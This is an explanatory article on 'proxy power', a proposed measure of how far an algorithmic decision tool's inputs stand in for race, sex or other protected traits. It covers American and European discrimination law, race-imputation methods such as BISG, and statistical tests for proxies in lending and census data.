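# Proxy power as a measure of indirect discrimination in algorithmic decision tools

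## What proxy power is and which legal question it answers

Proxy power is a proposed measure of how far a decision tool's inputs stand in for a protected characteristic. A decision tool is any model or rule that scores or selects people, such as a credit model, a résumé screener or an admissions formula. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. A tool that ignores race can still rely on zip code, school or income, which tend to differ between racial groups. Any input or combination of inputs that carries information about a protected characteristic in this way is a proxy for it.

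In the 2025 article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, law professor Frank Fagan proposed giving each tool a single score for its "total proxy power". Under his proposal, a decision-maker choosing between two tools that serve a lawful goal equally well should use the one with the lower score. No court or regulator appears to have adopted the measure by name.

### The loan example

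Fagan's main example compares two models that predict whether a borrower will repay. One uses credit score, income and age. The other uses a "digital footprint", the traces an online shopper leaves behind (device type, form of email address and time of day). The second model is modeled on a real study of about 250,000 credit purchases on a German shopping site, where such traces predicted default on small loans better than a credit score did. In Fagan's invented figures, both models predict repayment with 95 percent accuracy, but the credit-score model has a proxy power for race of 0.08 and the digital-footprint model has 0.05. Because the second model has lower proxy power and is just as accurate, it is the one to use.

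On Fagan's reading, 0.08 means that race, working indirectly through the inputs, accounts for 8 percent of the variation in loan repayment. Strictly, the figure is about who repays, and only by extension about whom the lender turns down. It does not mean that the lender wrongly refuses 8 percent of black applicants, or that a black applicant's chances are 8 percent lower. A score of 0.05 is not automatically acceptable either, because Fagan's basic test compares models, and a third model that scored 0.03 with the same accuracy would do better on it.

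### Correlation and R-squared

The first of the two statistical ideas behind these numbers is correlation. Two things correlate when knowing one helps in guessing the other, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely they go together. The common version, Pearson's, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship; some versions for categories such as race or national origin run from 0 to 1. Fagan imagines a correlation of 0.36 between the strength of a person's accent and national origin, and warns that this does not mean a strong accent makes foreign birth 36 percent more likely. The coefficient does not measure how much one variable shifts the other.

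R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression model accounts for. A regression is a formula that weights the inputs so as to come as close as possible to the known outcomes. Suppose a lender wants to predict how many dollars each borrower will repay and knows nothing about any of them. The best single guess is the average. The lender squares the amount by which that guess misses each borrower and adds up the squares, which gives the total variation. The lender then fits a regression and adds up the squared misses that remain:

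R² = 1 − (squared misses using the model ÷ squared misses using the average alone)

If the total falls from 1,000 to 350, R-squared is 0.65. Statisticians then say the model "explains" 65 percent of the variation, but they don't mean anything about causes by this.

With one input and an ordinary linear regression, R-squared is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.36 gives about 0.13. Fagan's accent example then supposes an R-squared of 22 percent, which would need a correlation of about 0.47. The two figures are best read as separate illustrations. In lending, where the outcome is often yes or no, analysts use a different kind of regression and a substitute such as McFadden's R-squared, which compares how probable the observed outcomes are with and without the inputs. Fagan also reads this substitute as a share of variation, though that description is less exact here.

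### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, roughly what they call disparate impact, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. A decision that relies on a proxy can be either kind. A college that uses a neutral-looking combination of test scores and volunteer hours to keep out East Asian applicants discriminates on purpose, and Fagan treats that as unlawful in the same way as an open racial rule. Proxy power is mainly for unintentional cases, such as a lender whose model has picked up a racial pattern that nobody noticed.

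The American law of disparate impact starts with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately shut out black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the act prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

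A Title VII case on this theory now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. A general imbalance in the workforce is not enough.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

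Proxy power belongs to the third step. Fagan assumes that the plaintiff has already proved a disparity and that the employer's or lender's goal is lawful, and asks only whether a better tool exists. Fagan finds a similar structure in the federal lending rules of the time, and extends the comparison to admissions after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious selection. The third step matters a great deal when the practice is a predictive model, because an employer that has trained a model to predict job performance can point to that prediction as proof that the model is job related. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, cites several legal scholars who expect most such models to survive step two for this reason. The plaintiff must then find another model among a vast number of possible ones, and needs some way to rank them.

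Proxy power does not fit the third step perfectly, though. A plaintiff at that step has to show a smaller disparate impact, which depends on results, while proxy power scores inputs. Fagan also defines indirect discrimination by its inputs, as allocation based on variables that can substitute for prohibited ones, and expects the tool with the lower score to have the milder effect. But in Fagan's example about divorced borrowers, the replacement model counts as less disparate only if it would lend to at least one more divorcee than the old one. A plaintiff who relied on proxy power would also need this kind of evidence about results.

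### Why deleting race does not remove it

Removing race from the data, which computer scientists call "blindness", may not prevent discrimination. Tschantz reports that the approach has little support among researchers. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly black. At first the bank uses each applicant's race to decide on home loans. It then deletes the race column and approves applicants from the two mostly white zip codes instead, so almost the same people get loans as before.

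This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. A learning algorithm searches past records for patterns that help predict repayment. If repayment in those records differs by race, for whatever historical reason, and zip code does too, then zip code will help predict repayment and the algorithm will give it weight. Deleting race from the data can increase that weight, because zip code then substitutes for some of the missing information.

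Deleting zip code as well does not solve the problem, because inputs that look innocent individually can reveal a characteristic together. In Fagan's example, a bank uses a recent change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts as a stand-in for divorce, though neither reveals much alone. In Tschantz's example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better clue to immigrant status when combined with the country they live in. The bank also cannot remove every input that correlates with race, because income, debt and credit score all do, and without them it would have very little basis for lending decisions. Since nearly every useful input is a proxy to some degree, finding that a tool contains proxies is uninformative without knowing how much they matter.

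### Capacity and use

Tschantz distinguishes two things that determine how much a proxy matters. Proxy capacity is how accurately someone could recover the protected characteristic from the input, and proxy use is how much the input changes the tool's decisions. In everyday language, people use "proxy" for both, as in "zip code is a proxy for race in lending" (capacity) and "the credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race" (use).

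An input can have capacity without proxy use. In the simplest case, a lender holds zip codes on file but gives them no weight. The bank with four zip codes can provide another example. Suppose it approves applicants from one mostly white area and one mostly black area, perhaps because both are suburbs, and refuses applicants from the other two. Zip code could still reveal race, but the bank's grouping of the zip codes does not, because each group contains one area of each kind. Datta and colleagues count this as no use of race, and they argue that a definition that condemned it would be too strict to enforce. They reach this result because they test the intermediate step that the tool computes from the input. A cruder audit that tested whole inputs would flag this bank, because zip code has capacity and also affects the decision.

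A decision tool can also use a feature that has no capacity to act as a proxy for race. Suppose the bank also records how keen each applicant is to have a loan, and this affects its decisions. Keenness is unrelated to race in this example, so it is not a proxy for race, however heavily the bank relies on it.

Fagan's total proxy power is an attempt to express both quantities as one number. For each input, the analyst combines how strongly it correlates with the protected characteristic and how important it is for explaining the outcome, then adds up the results across the inputs. An input that scores zero on either measure should contribute nothing. Fagan calls this an intuitive picture and admits that it can produce measurement errors. The choice of formula also matters a good deal.

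### Inputs and results

An outcome gap is the difference between groups in average scores or selection rates. A plaintiff shows this gap at the first step of a disparate-impact case, and anyone with the decisions and the applicants' race can calculate it without examining how the tool works. Proxy power concerns how the tool's inputs work, and it often, but not always, rises and falls with the outcome gap.

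Datta and colleagues describe a bank that discriminates by zip code and hides it by making extra offers to people who showed little interest in a loan and would probably decline. Suppose 100 applicants come from mostly white areas and 100 from mostly black areas, and half of each group is keen to borrow. The bank offers loans to the 50 keen applicants in the white areas and the 50 lukewarm ones in the black areas. Both groups have an offer rate of 50 percent, so the outcome gap is zero, but no keen applicant in the black areas gets an offer. An auditor who looks inside the tool will find that it sorts people by zip code, a near-substitute for race. Fagan's score might also detect the discrimination, depending on how it weighs inputs. Fagan sometimes weighs an input by its importance for the tool's decisions and sometimes by its importance for the real-world outcome, such as repayment, and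 only the first method would reliably detect it.

Conversely, an input can correlate with race, drive the result and produce a gap, yet still seem wrongly described as a proxy. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele, used to predict sickle cell anemia. The allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, but the test predicts the disease for biological reasons that have little to do with race. A score that combines correlation with importance would still be high. Fagan would have to answer by comparing the test with alternatives. If no other test predicts the disease as well, there is no less discriminatory alternative and the test stays. That result seems right, but it means that a high score alone cannot show that anything is wrong.

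Shares of variation also have no direction, so an R-squared of 0.08 can occur whether the inputs work against black applicants or in their favor. If one proxy lowers a group's scores and another raises them by the same amount, the outcome gap may disappear while the sum of the two proxies' power grows. Analysts should therefore report the outcome gap alongside the proxy power score.

### From computer science to a legal test

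In 2017, Datta and colleagues defined proxy use by combining association and influence. A program has proxy use when some step inside it is strongly associated with the protected class and has a causal effect on the output. They measure the two separately, each with its own threshold, and leave people to judge whether a given use is acceptable, since business necessity may excuse it. Their method requires access to the program's code.

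In a 2022 survey, Tschantz compared this definition with several others and found problems with all of them. Each element of these definitions can be made precise in many ways, so an auditor with enough choices could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any input a proxy. Tschantz finds no firm cutoffs and doubts that the concept of proxy discrimination alone can determine which models to ban.

Fagan's proposal has the same two ingredients as the earlier work, though its definition of the score draws on regression methods and on legal and economic writing about removing bias from statistical models. The main difference is that Fagan uses the score to rank two tools rather than to decide whether a single tool engages in proxy discrimination, so the proposal needs no threshold to begin with. This more modest task avoids part of Tschantz's criticism, but not the part about the many ways of measuring,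 because two reasonable formulas may rank the same two tools differently.

### How far the law is still enforced

Fagan wrote when federal agencies brought disparate-impact cases, but most of that enforcement has since stopped. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) justifies the order by arguing that disparate-impact liability requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes and so violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition critical of the order, reports in *Trump's Executive Order* that Trump told enforcement agencies to give such cases low priority and pressed them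 to drop pending ones.

The agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded the disparate-impact part of its civil rights rules in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department did the same in July, and will treat a school policy that falls harder on one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By about October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

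None of this repealed a statute. Title VII still contains the three steps, and *Griggs* is still a Supreme Court precedent. Private plaintiffs can sue without the EEOC's support, and state-law claims survive, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Those state-law claims are not fully secure, because Trump also asked the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides such state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. But under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers schools and other bodies that receive federal money, only the government could bring disparate-impact claims, so once an agency gives up its rule, nobody can bring the claim in federal court.

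The change that bears most directly on proxy power is the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion of June 9, 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which told the EEOC that the agency's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer would pass step two by showing that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. An alternative proposed at step three would have to be "equally effective", taking cost into account, and would be rejected if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. The opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, and it binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains.

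If courts accepted that reading, step three would decide almost every contested case, and the plaintiff would have to offer a tool that is no worse than the existing one in any respect. The loan example, in which both models are exactly 95 percent accurate, could in principle meet that standard, provided the new model costs no more to run and narrows the gap in results. Fagan's more ambitious suggestion, that courts might treat very small losses of accuracy as no loss, would probably fail.

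The same opinion creates a difficulty for employers who want to use the measure before anyone sues. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that chooses a tool because it has lower proxy power for race, and records that reason, could face a claim of direct discrimination.

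## Measuring how well the inputs reveal a protected characteristic

Proxy capacity is how well a tool's inputs reveal a protected characteristic. An analyst can measure it without looking inside the tool, but has to know which people in the data belong to the protected group. Organizations often lack that information.

### Where group membership comes from

The best source of data on a protected characteristic is people's own answers on a form, but many lenders avoid asking. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American lending for *The Fair Lending Model*. They found that institutions were wary of collecting demographic data, possibly because a lender that collects it must then test for discrimination. Election researchers have a similar problem, because most states do not record race when people register to vote (*Statistical Assessments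 of Representational Reforms*, 2026).

Analysts therefore estimate race from other information, which statisticians call imputation. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal lending regulator, described it in a 2014 white paper, and many lenders took this as tacit approval. BISG combines two sets of census figures, the racial makeup of a person's neighborhood and the frequency of the person's surname within each racial group:

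probability of a race, given surname and place ∝ share of the neighborhood's residents who are of that race × share of people of that race who have the surname

Suppose a loan applicant lives in a neighborhood that is 30 percent black and 70 percent white, and has a surname shared by 6 in 1,000 black Americans but only 2 in 1,000 white Americans. Among 1,000 residents, we would expect 1.8 black people and 1.4 white people with that surname. The probability that the applicant is black is therefore 1.8 ÷ 3.2, or 56 percent. In a neighborhood that is 5 percent black, the probability for the same surname is only 14 percent. A variant of this method, called BIFSG, also uses first names.

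### How imputation errors bias the result

BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This is doubtful for broad categories. For example, Americans of Vietnamese and Indian descent both count as Asian, but they have different surnames and often live in different places. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) reduces the problem by adding voter records that show which surnames occur where.

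*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many minority surnames because few people have them. BISG also seems to work less well for younger people, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) found that these errors often correlate with the outcome under study, which generally makes racial disparities look smaller than they are. The paper's correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, residence and other recorded facts are held fixed. Disparity estimates also often look more precise than they are, because researchers usually report a margin of error that leaves out the uncertainty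 in the race estimates, as *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out.

Imputation can also make a strong proxy look weaker. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives an example in which the imputation method assigns a probability of 0.9 to every member of a group and 0.1 to everyone else. Suppose 95 percent of the applicants with a certain occupation belong to the group. The analyst will estimate 86 percent (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and will miss the proxy if the cutoff is 95 percent. Sharma's remedy is to lower the cutoff by as much as imputation lowers the estimate, which requires a sample of people whose race is known.

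The correction works only if the imputation errors are unrelated to the input being tested. Zip code, the best-known proxy for race, fails this condition because BISG already uses location. An analyst who tested zip code against BISG estimates, the usual substitute for recorded race, would mostly get back the census figures used to produce them and would learn little about the lender's own applicants.

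### Measures for a single input

Once the analyst has data on group membership, the simplest approach is to test one input at a time. Fagan's correlations do this, and software can now calculate them quickly even for large datasets.

A single correlation can hide a great deal, however, because many proxies work in only one direction. In a variation on Fagan's accent example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are foreign-born. Fifty of those 200 have a strong accent, and nobody else does. A strong accent then proves foreign birth, although the lack of one proves nothing. The standard measures give these results:

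| Measure | What it calculates | Result for accent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely the two go together, with 0 for no linear relationship | 0.46 |
| Cramér's V | A version for categories, from 0 to 1, based on how far the counts depart from what chance would produce | 0.46 |
| R-squared | The share of the variation in foreign birth that accent accounts for | 0.21 |
| Mutual information | How much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about group membership | 0.09, where the maximum is 0.50 |
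| AUC | The probability that a random group member ranks above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | 0.625 |

These results are correct, but they are averages over all 1,000 applicants, and for the 950 without a strong accent, the input is only weak evidence. An analyst looking for scores close to 1 would conclude that accent is at most a moderate proxy.

Another weakness of ordinary correlation is that it detects only relationships that run steadily upward or downward. If most people in a middle band of an input belong to a group, but few people above or below that band do, the correlation can be close to zero. AUC has the same weakness when the analyst ranks people by the raw value of the input. Cramér's V and mutual information can detect such a band, but they still give a low score to a value that few people have.

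### Husbands and wives in the Adult data

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) uses mutual information to look for proxies for sex and race in the UCI Adult dataset. This extract from the 1994 US census covers 48,842 people, and researchers often use it to test predictions of income. The strongest candidate proxy for sex was "relationship", meaning the person's relationship to the householder, which scored 0.271. Marital status was next, at 0.112.

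Relationship reveals sex almost perfectly for the 45 percent of people in the dataset who are categorized as "husband" or "wife". All but one of the 19,716 people in the "husband" category are men, and all but three of the 2,331 in the "wife" category are women. The overall score is only 0.271 because categories such as "own child" and "not in family" contain large numbers of both sexes.

The scale also makes the score of 0.271 look smaller than it is. Weerts and colleagues describe mutual information as running from 0 to 1, but their counts give 0.271 only with natural logarithms, and on that scale the highest possible score for sex in this dataset is about 0.635. The relationship variable therefore removes about 43 percent of the uncertainty about a person's sex. An analyst who compares mutual information across groups should divide each score by the maximum for that group, because the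 maximum is much lower for small groups.

Native country was the best candidate proxy for race, with a score of 0.094. For instance, all 23 people from Laos are in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but that is too few people to conclude much from.

### Sharma's test for concentrated groups

Sharma's test, from November 2026, measures the most revealing part of an input instead of the average. It has four steps:

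1. Choose a group and calculate its share of everyone in the data.
2. Divide the input into regions. For an input such as occupation, each category is a region. For a number such as income, the analyst can rank people and split them into ten groups of equal size.
3. Calculate the protected group's share of each region and keep the highest.
4. Compare that share with a threshold that depends on the group's size. If it reaches the threshold, the input counts as a proxy.

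The threshold has to vary because a fixed one would treat groups very differently. Take a cutoff of 95 percent. For a group that makes up half the population, a person's odds of membership start at 1 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1, so the evidence from the input has to multiply the odds by 19. For a group that makes up 3 percent, the evidence would have to multiply them by about 614, and for one that makes up 80 percent, by only 4.75. Sharma instead keeps the multiplier, B, the same for every group and calculates the threshold from it:

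T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the people in the data. With B = 19, the threshold for a group that makes up 20 percent of the data is 3.8 ÷ 4.6, or 0.826. For a group that makes up 3 percent, it is 0.57 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.37. An input would count as a proxy for the smaller group if that group made up at least 37 percent of some region.

Sharma compared this test with the older measures on 10,000 artificial records, 20 percent of which belonged to group members. The chance of membership rose steadily with the value of the first input. For the second, members were concentrated in the middle of the range. The third was a yes-or-no input for which only 1 percent of people had a "yes". For the results below, Sharma set the true concentration in the most revealing region of each input at the 0.826 threshold.

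| Measure | Steady rise | Pocket in the middle | Rare "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration (Sharma's test) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Cramér's V | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.098 | 0.009 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Only the highest concentration stays on roughly the same scale for all three inputs. It was slightly below the threshold each time, so the test can miss borderline proxies, but with a stronger relationship (B = 40) all three inputs exceeded 0.826. The comparison somewhat understates how well AUC can perform, because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of the numerical inputs. A model fitted to recognize the pocket would have an AUC of about 0.70. Such a model wouldn't help much with the rare "yes", because AUC is an average and 99 percent of people have a "no".

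On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also flagged work in private households, where 94 percent of the 242 workers are women, although its mutual information with sex is only 0.004. Some other results are harder to interpret. Birth in the Dominican Republic counted as a proxy for the racial category "other" because 20 percent of the people born there are in that category, compared with less than 1 percent of the whole dataset. A rule that turned away everyone born there would mostly affect people outside that category. For white people, who make up 86 percent of the dataset, the threshold is 99.1 percent, and no value of any input reached it.

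The results also depend on how the analyst divides people into regions. If everyone is in one region, the highest concentration equals the group's overall share, and if each person is in a separate region, it is always 100 percent. With many small regions, some will pass by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval. The choice of B matters even more. Sharma leaves it to each organization and suggests using inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, but this would build the industry's current habits into the standard. Regulators offer little help. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that there was still no "concrete, crispy, guidance" on how to test.

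Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. These interests do not affect the arithmetic, but a lender that reports a favorable result should also disclose its value of B and the size of its regions.

Whether an average or a peak is the better measure depends on the purpose. An input value that 1 percent of applicants have can have little effect on a lender's overall results, however revealing it is, so an average suits Fagan's comparison between whole tools. But if one of those applicants claims direct discrimination, the low average does not answer the claim. An analyst who reports only an average should at least look at the table of counts, as Weerts and colleagues did.

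### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Organizations usually delete an input they identify as a proxy, but deleting it can make predictions less accurate. Sharma proposes changing the input's values instead. Length of credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but can also reveal that someone is older. If the lender caps the number of years, a very long history no longer reveals the applicant's age, but the lender can still distinguish short histories from medium ones.

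The general method uses a second model, which Sharma calls an adjuster, to calculate a correction from a person's other inputs and add it to the proxy. The adjuster is trained to lower the highest concentration of the protected group while keeping the corrections small. Only training requires data on group membership.

In tests on artificial data, every proxy passed Sharma's test after adjustment. When the proxy was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up 12 percent of the data but at least 29 percent of the people without a high school diploma. Deleting education reduced the AUC of the income predictions from 0.896 to 0.887. One type of adjuster, tested at three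 strengths, kept between 51 and 89 percent of that difference, with stronger adjustments keeping less. Education counted as a proxy only because Sharma set B at 3 for this example. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 72 percent instead of 29 percent.

The method is seriously limited because the inputs, taken together, can reveal as much about race after the adjustment as before. The adjusted value is the original value plus a correction that depends only on the other inputs, which the decision tool still has. A flexible enough tool could learn to calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with what single inputs reveal.

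The legal status of adjusted inputs is also unclear. Sharma does not claim that they comply with every discrimination law, and notes that the legality of using group membership during development is unsettled. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry do not think they can use demographics directly when building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

### Testing inputs together

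Inputs can fully reveal a protected characteristic in combination even when each one alone reveals nothing about it. For example, a person might flip two fair coins and belong to a group if the coins match. Given the result of either coin alone, the chance of membership is 50 percent. Each coin therefore has zero correlation and zero mutual information with membership, its AUC is 0.5, and the highest concentration is no more than the group's overall share. But anyone who sees both coins knows for certain whether the person is in the group.

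Real combinations are less extreme. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that later began to admit girls. Everyone above a certain age who attended the school is male. Attendance alone does not reveal sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone does not reveal it either. An analyst who knew the school's history could create an input for attendance during the boys-only years and test that. Other cases are much harder to anticipate. For instance, precise location data can show whether someone visits a mosque or which bathroom they use.

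Testing every combination of inputs is impractical. Fifty inputs make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and if each test had a 5 percent false alarm rate, about 60 of the pairs would be flagged by chance alone. A better approach is to train a model to predict the protected characteristic from all the inputs at once, and test it on people who were not in its training data. Weerts and colleagues suggest using the same type of model as the decision tool, so that the test can find any pattern the tool could find. A simple linear model would completely miss the pattern in the coin example.

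*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to seven datasets. The inputs in the Adult data predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, although no single input came close to revealing it for everyone. In a set of chest X-rays, the AUC for sex was 0.998. Race was harder to predict from census data on employment, with an AUC of about 0.68. That figure comes from logistic regression, a fairly simple method, so a more flexible model might do better.

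Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether these differences matter. To imitate biased records, they changed good outcomes to bad ones for people from the disadvantaged group in the training data. They trained models without the protected characteristic as an input and tested them on unaltered records. When they changed the record of every high-earning woman in the Adult data, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified grew from 8 to 55 percentage points. In the employment data, where the inputs revealed much less about race, the corresponding gap grew only from 5 to 9 points. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but within each one, biased records did less damage when the researchers removed the inputs most closely related to the protected characteristic. This suggests that the proxies were at least partly responsible.

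A joint test gives one number and does not identify the inputs responsible. This matters little when Fagan compares whole tools. Total proxy power has a greater problem because it measures each input separately and adds the results. The total would be zero for a tool that used only the two coins, even though the tool could sort people perfectly by group. If a tool used both zip code and county, the total would count much of the same information twice.

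Current practice in lending has the same gap. According to Black and colleagues, lenders check whether each input on its own is highly correlated with a protected characteristic, and often sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Both coins would be on the green list if they helped predict repayment. Lenders also examine the results of their riskiest models separately, which may reveal a problem that the input review missed.

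### When the law treats a proxy as the characteristic itself

A very strong proxy can turn a claim of indirect discrimination into one of direct discrimination. This matters greatly in Europe, where a decision-maker can defend indirect discrimination by showing a good reason for it but can rarely defend direct discrimination. Courts do not use a statistical cutoff for when a proxy is strong enough to do this, and their standards vary by country.

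UK courts ask whether the rule and the characteristic correspond exactly. In *James v Eastleigh*, the standard example, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Charging men aged 60 to 64 while admitting women of the same age for free was direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that the rule does not have to disadvantage every member of the group, but everyone it disadvantages must be a member. Correlation is therefore the wrong measure, because retirement status and sex are only loosely related across the whole population. The highest concentration, with a threshold of 100 percent, is closer to the UK courts' test.

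The test in EU law is whether there is an "inextricable link" between the rule and the characteristic, as there is between pregnancy and sex. In the 2021 *WABE* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered employers that banned religious, political and philosophical signs at work. It held that a ban on all visible signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Some people wear large signs for political reasons, so this standard is broader than exact correspondence.

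But a strong statistical pattern is not enough in EU law. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the same court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself show their ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues therefore doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as a proxy for race, even though all 23 people from Laos in the Adult data are in one racial category. They think "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly qualify, because the words refer to sex. They conclude that the courts are asking whether the person would have met the criterion if they had not had the protected characteristic. No court has said this explicitly, and it is unclear how complicated a combination of inputs the courts would consider.

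Intent matters much more in American constitutional law. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs. About 98 percent of veterans were men, because the military had excluded women from most positions. The Court still upheld the law, finding that the legislature had not adopted it "because of" its effect on women. Sharma's test would easily flag veteran status as a proxy for being male, since a veteran's odds of being a man were about 49 to 1. But the UK test might not have helped the plaintiff either, because the preference also disadvantaged every man who was not a veteran.

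American courts have been inconsistent about other proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that they have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles that are strongly associated with race. It argues that what counts as a racial proxy is a political and moral question, and that programmers now often answer it when they choose a model's inputs. Fagan would reduce the uncertainty by prohibiting near-perfect substitutes regardless of intent.

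### Hellman's proxy problem

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2025) uses two examples to compare three common accounts of what makes something a proxy. In one, a life insurer's model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, although the law bars the insurer from using genetic information. In the other, a bank's model uses zip code to predict repayment and excludes a disproportionate number of black and Latino borrowers, which nobody intended.

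| What makes an input a proxy | Facebook group | Zip code |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected characteristic | Yes | No |
| Past discrimination explains its connection with the characteristic | Probably not | Yes |
| Someone chose it in order to select people by the characteristic | No | No |

Zip code fails the first definition because it also reflects wealth and income, which would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. Sharma separately objects that, under definitions of this kind, the same input could be a proxy when a lender predicts one outcome but not when it predicts another. Under the third definition, which Hellman finds in *Feeney*, machine learning models would almost never use proxies, because they have no intentions.

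Hellman thinks that all three definitions describe real uses of the word "proxy" and that no fact about proxies can show which is correct. It is more useful to ask when the law should treat an input as if it were the protected characteristic. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some characteristics and not others. In Hellman's view, the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. The law should treat an input the same way if a protected characteristic helps cause the result and if using the input sends a similar message. By this standard, a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. Zip code in lending is a closer case, but its association with past racial exclusion makes it a plausible proxy for race. A preference for students whose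 parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if a college adopts it to increase racial diversity.

On this account, a high score for proxy capacity does not determine whether the law should treat an input as if it were race or sex. The account is also hard to apply to combinations of inputs that only a computer would find. If a model could identify women with near certainty from a hundred minor details of their online behavior, those details might have no social meaning that anyone would recognize as demeaning. Hellman's standard might then permit their use, even though they would be a far more accurate proxy than attendance at Wellesley.

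## Measuring how far the tool relies on its proxies, and combining the two measures

Fagan's score combines proxy capacity with proxy use, which is how much a proxy changes the tool's decisions. The way it combines them is simple, but the results depend on choices that the proposal leaves open. Computer scientists and insurance researchers have developed more exact methods.

### Multiplying and adding

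Fagan describes the calculation only in words. Multiplying each input's correlation with the protected characteristic by its importance, and adding up the products, gives:

total proxy power = (correlation × importance of input 1) + (correlation × importance of input 2) + …

An input that has a correlation of 0.4 with race and accounts for 20 percent of the variation in loan repayment would contribute 0.08 (0.4 × 0.2). In a footnote, Fagan calls this product a "potentially inaccurate" measure of race's indirect effect.

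One inaccuracy is that Fagan reads the score as a share of variation, although it combines R-squared with a correlation that hasn't been squared. If race were related to repayment only through this one input, it would account for 0.4² × 0.2, or 3.2 percent, of the variation in repayment. Squaring the correlation fixes the problem for a single input, but it also makes weak proxies count for much less, which can change the ranking of tools that have several inputs.

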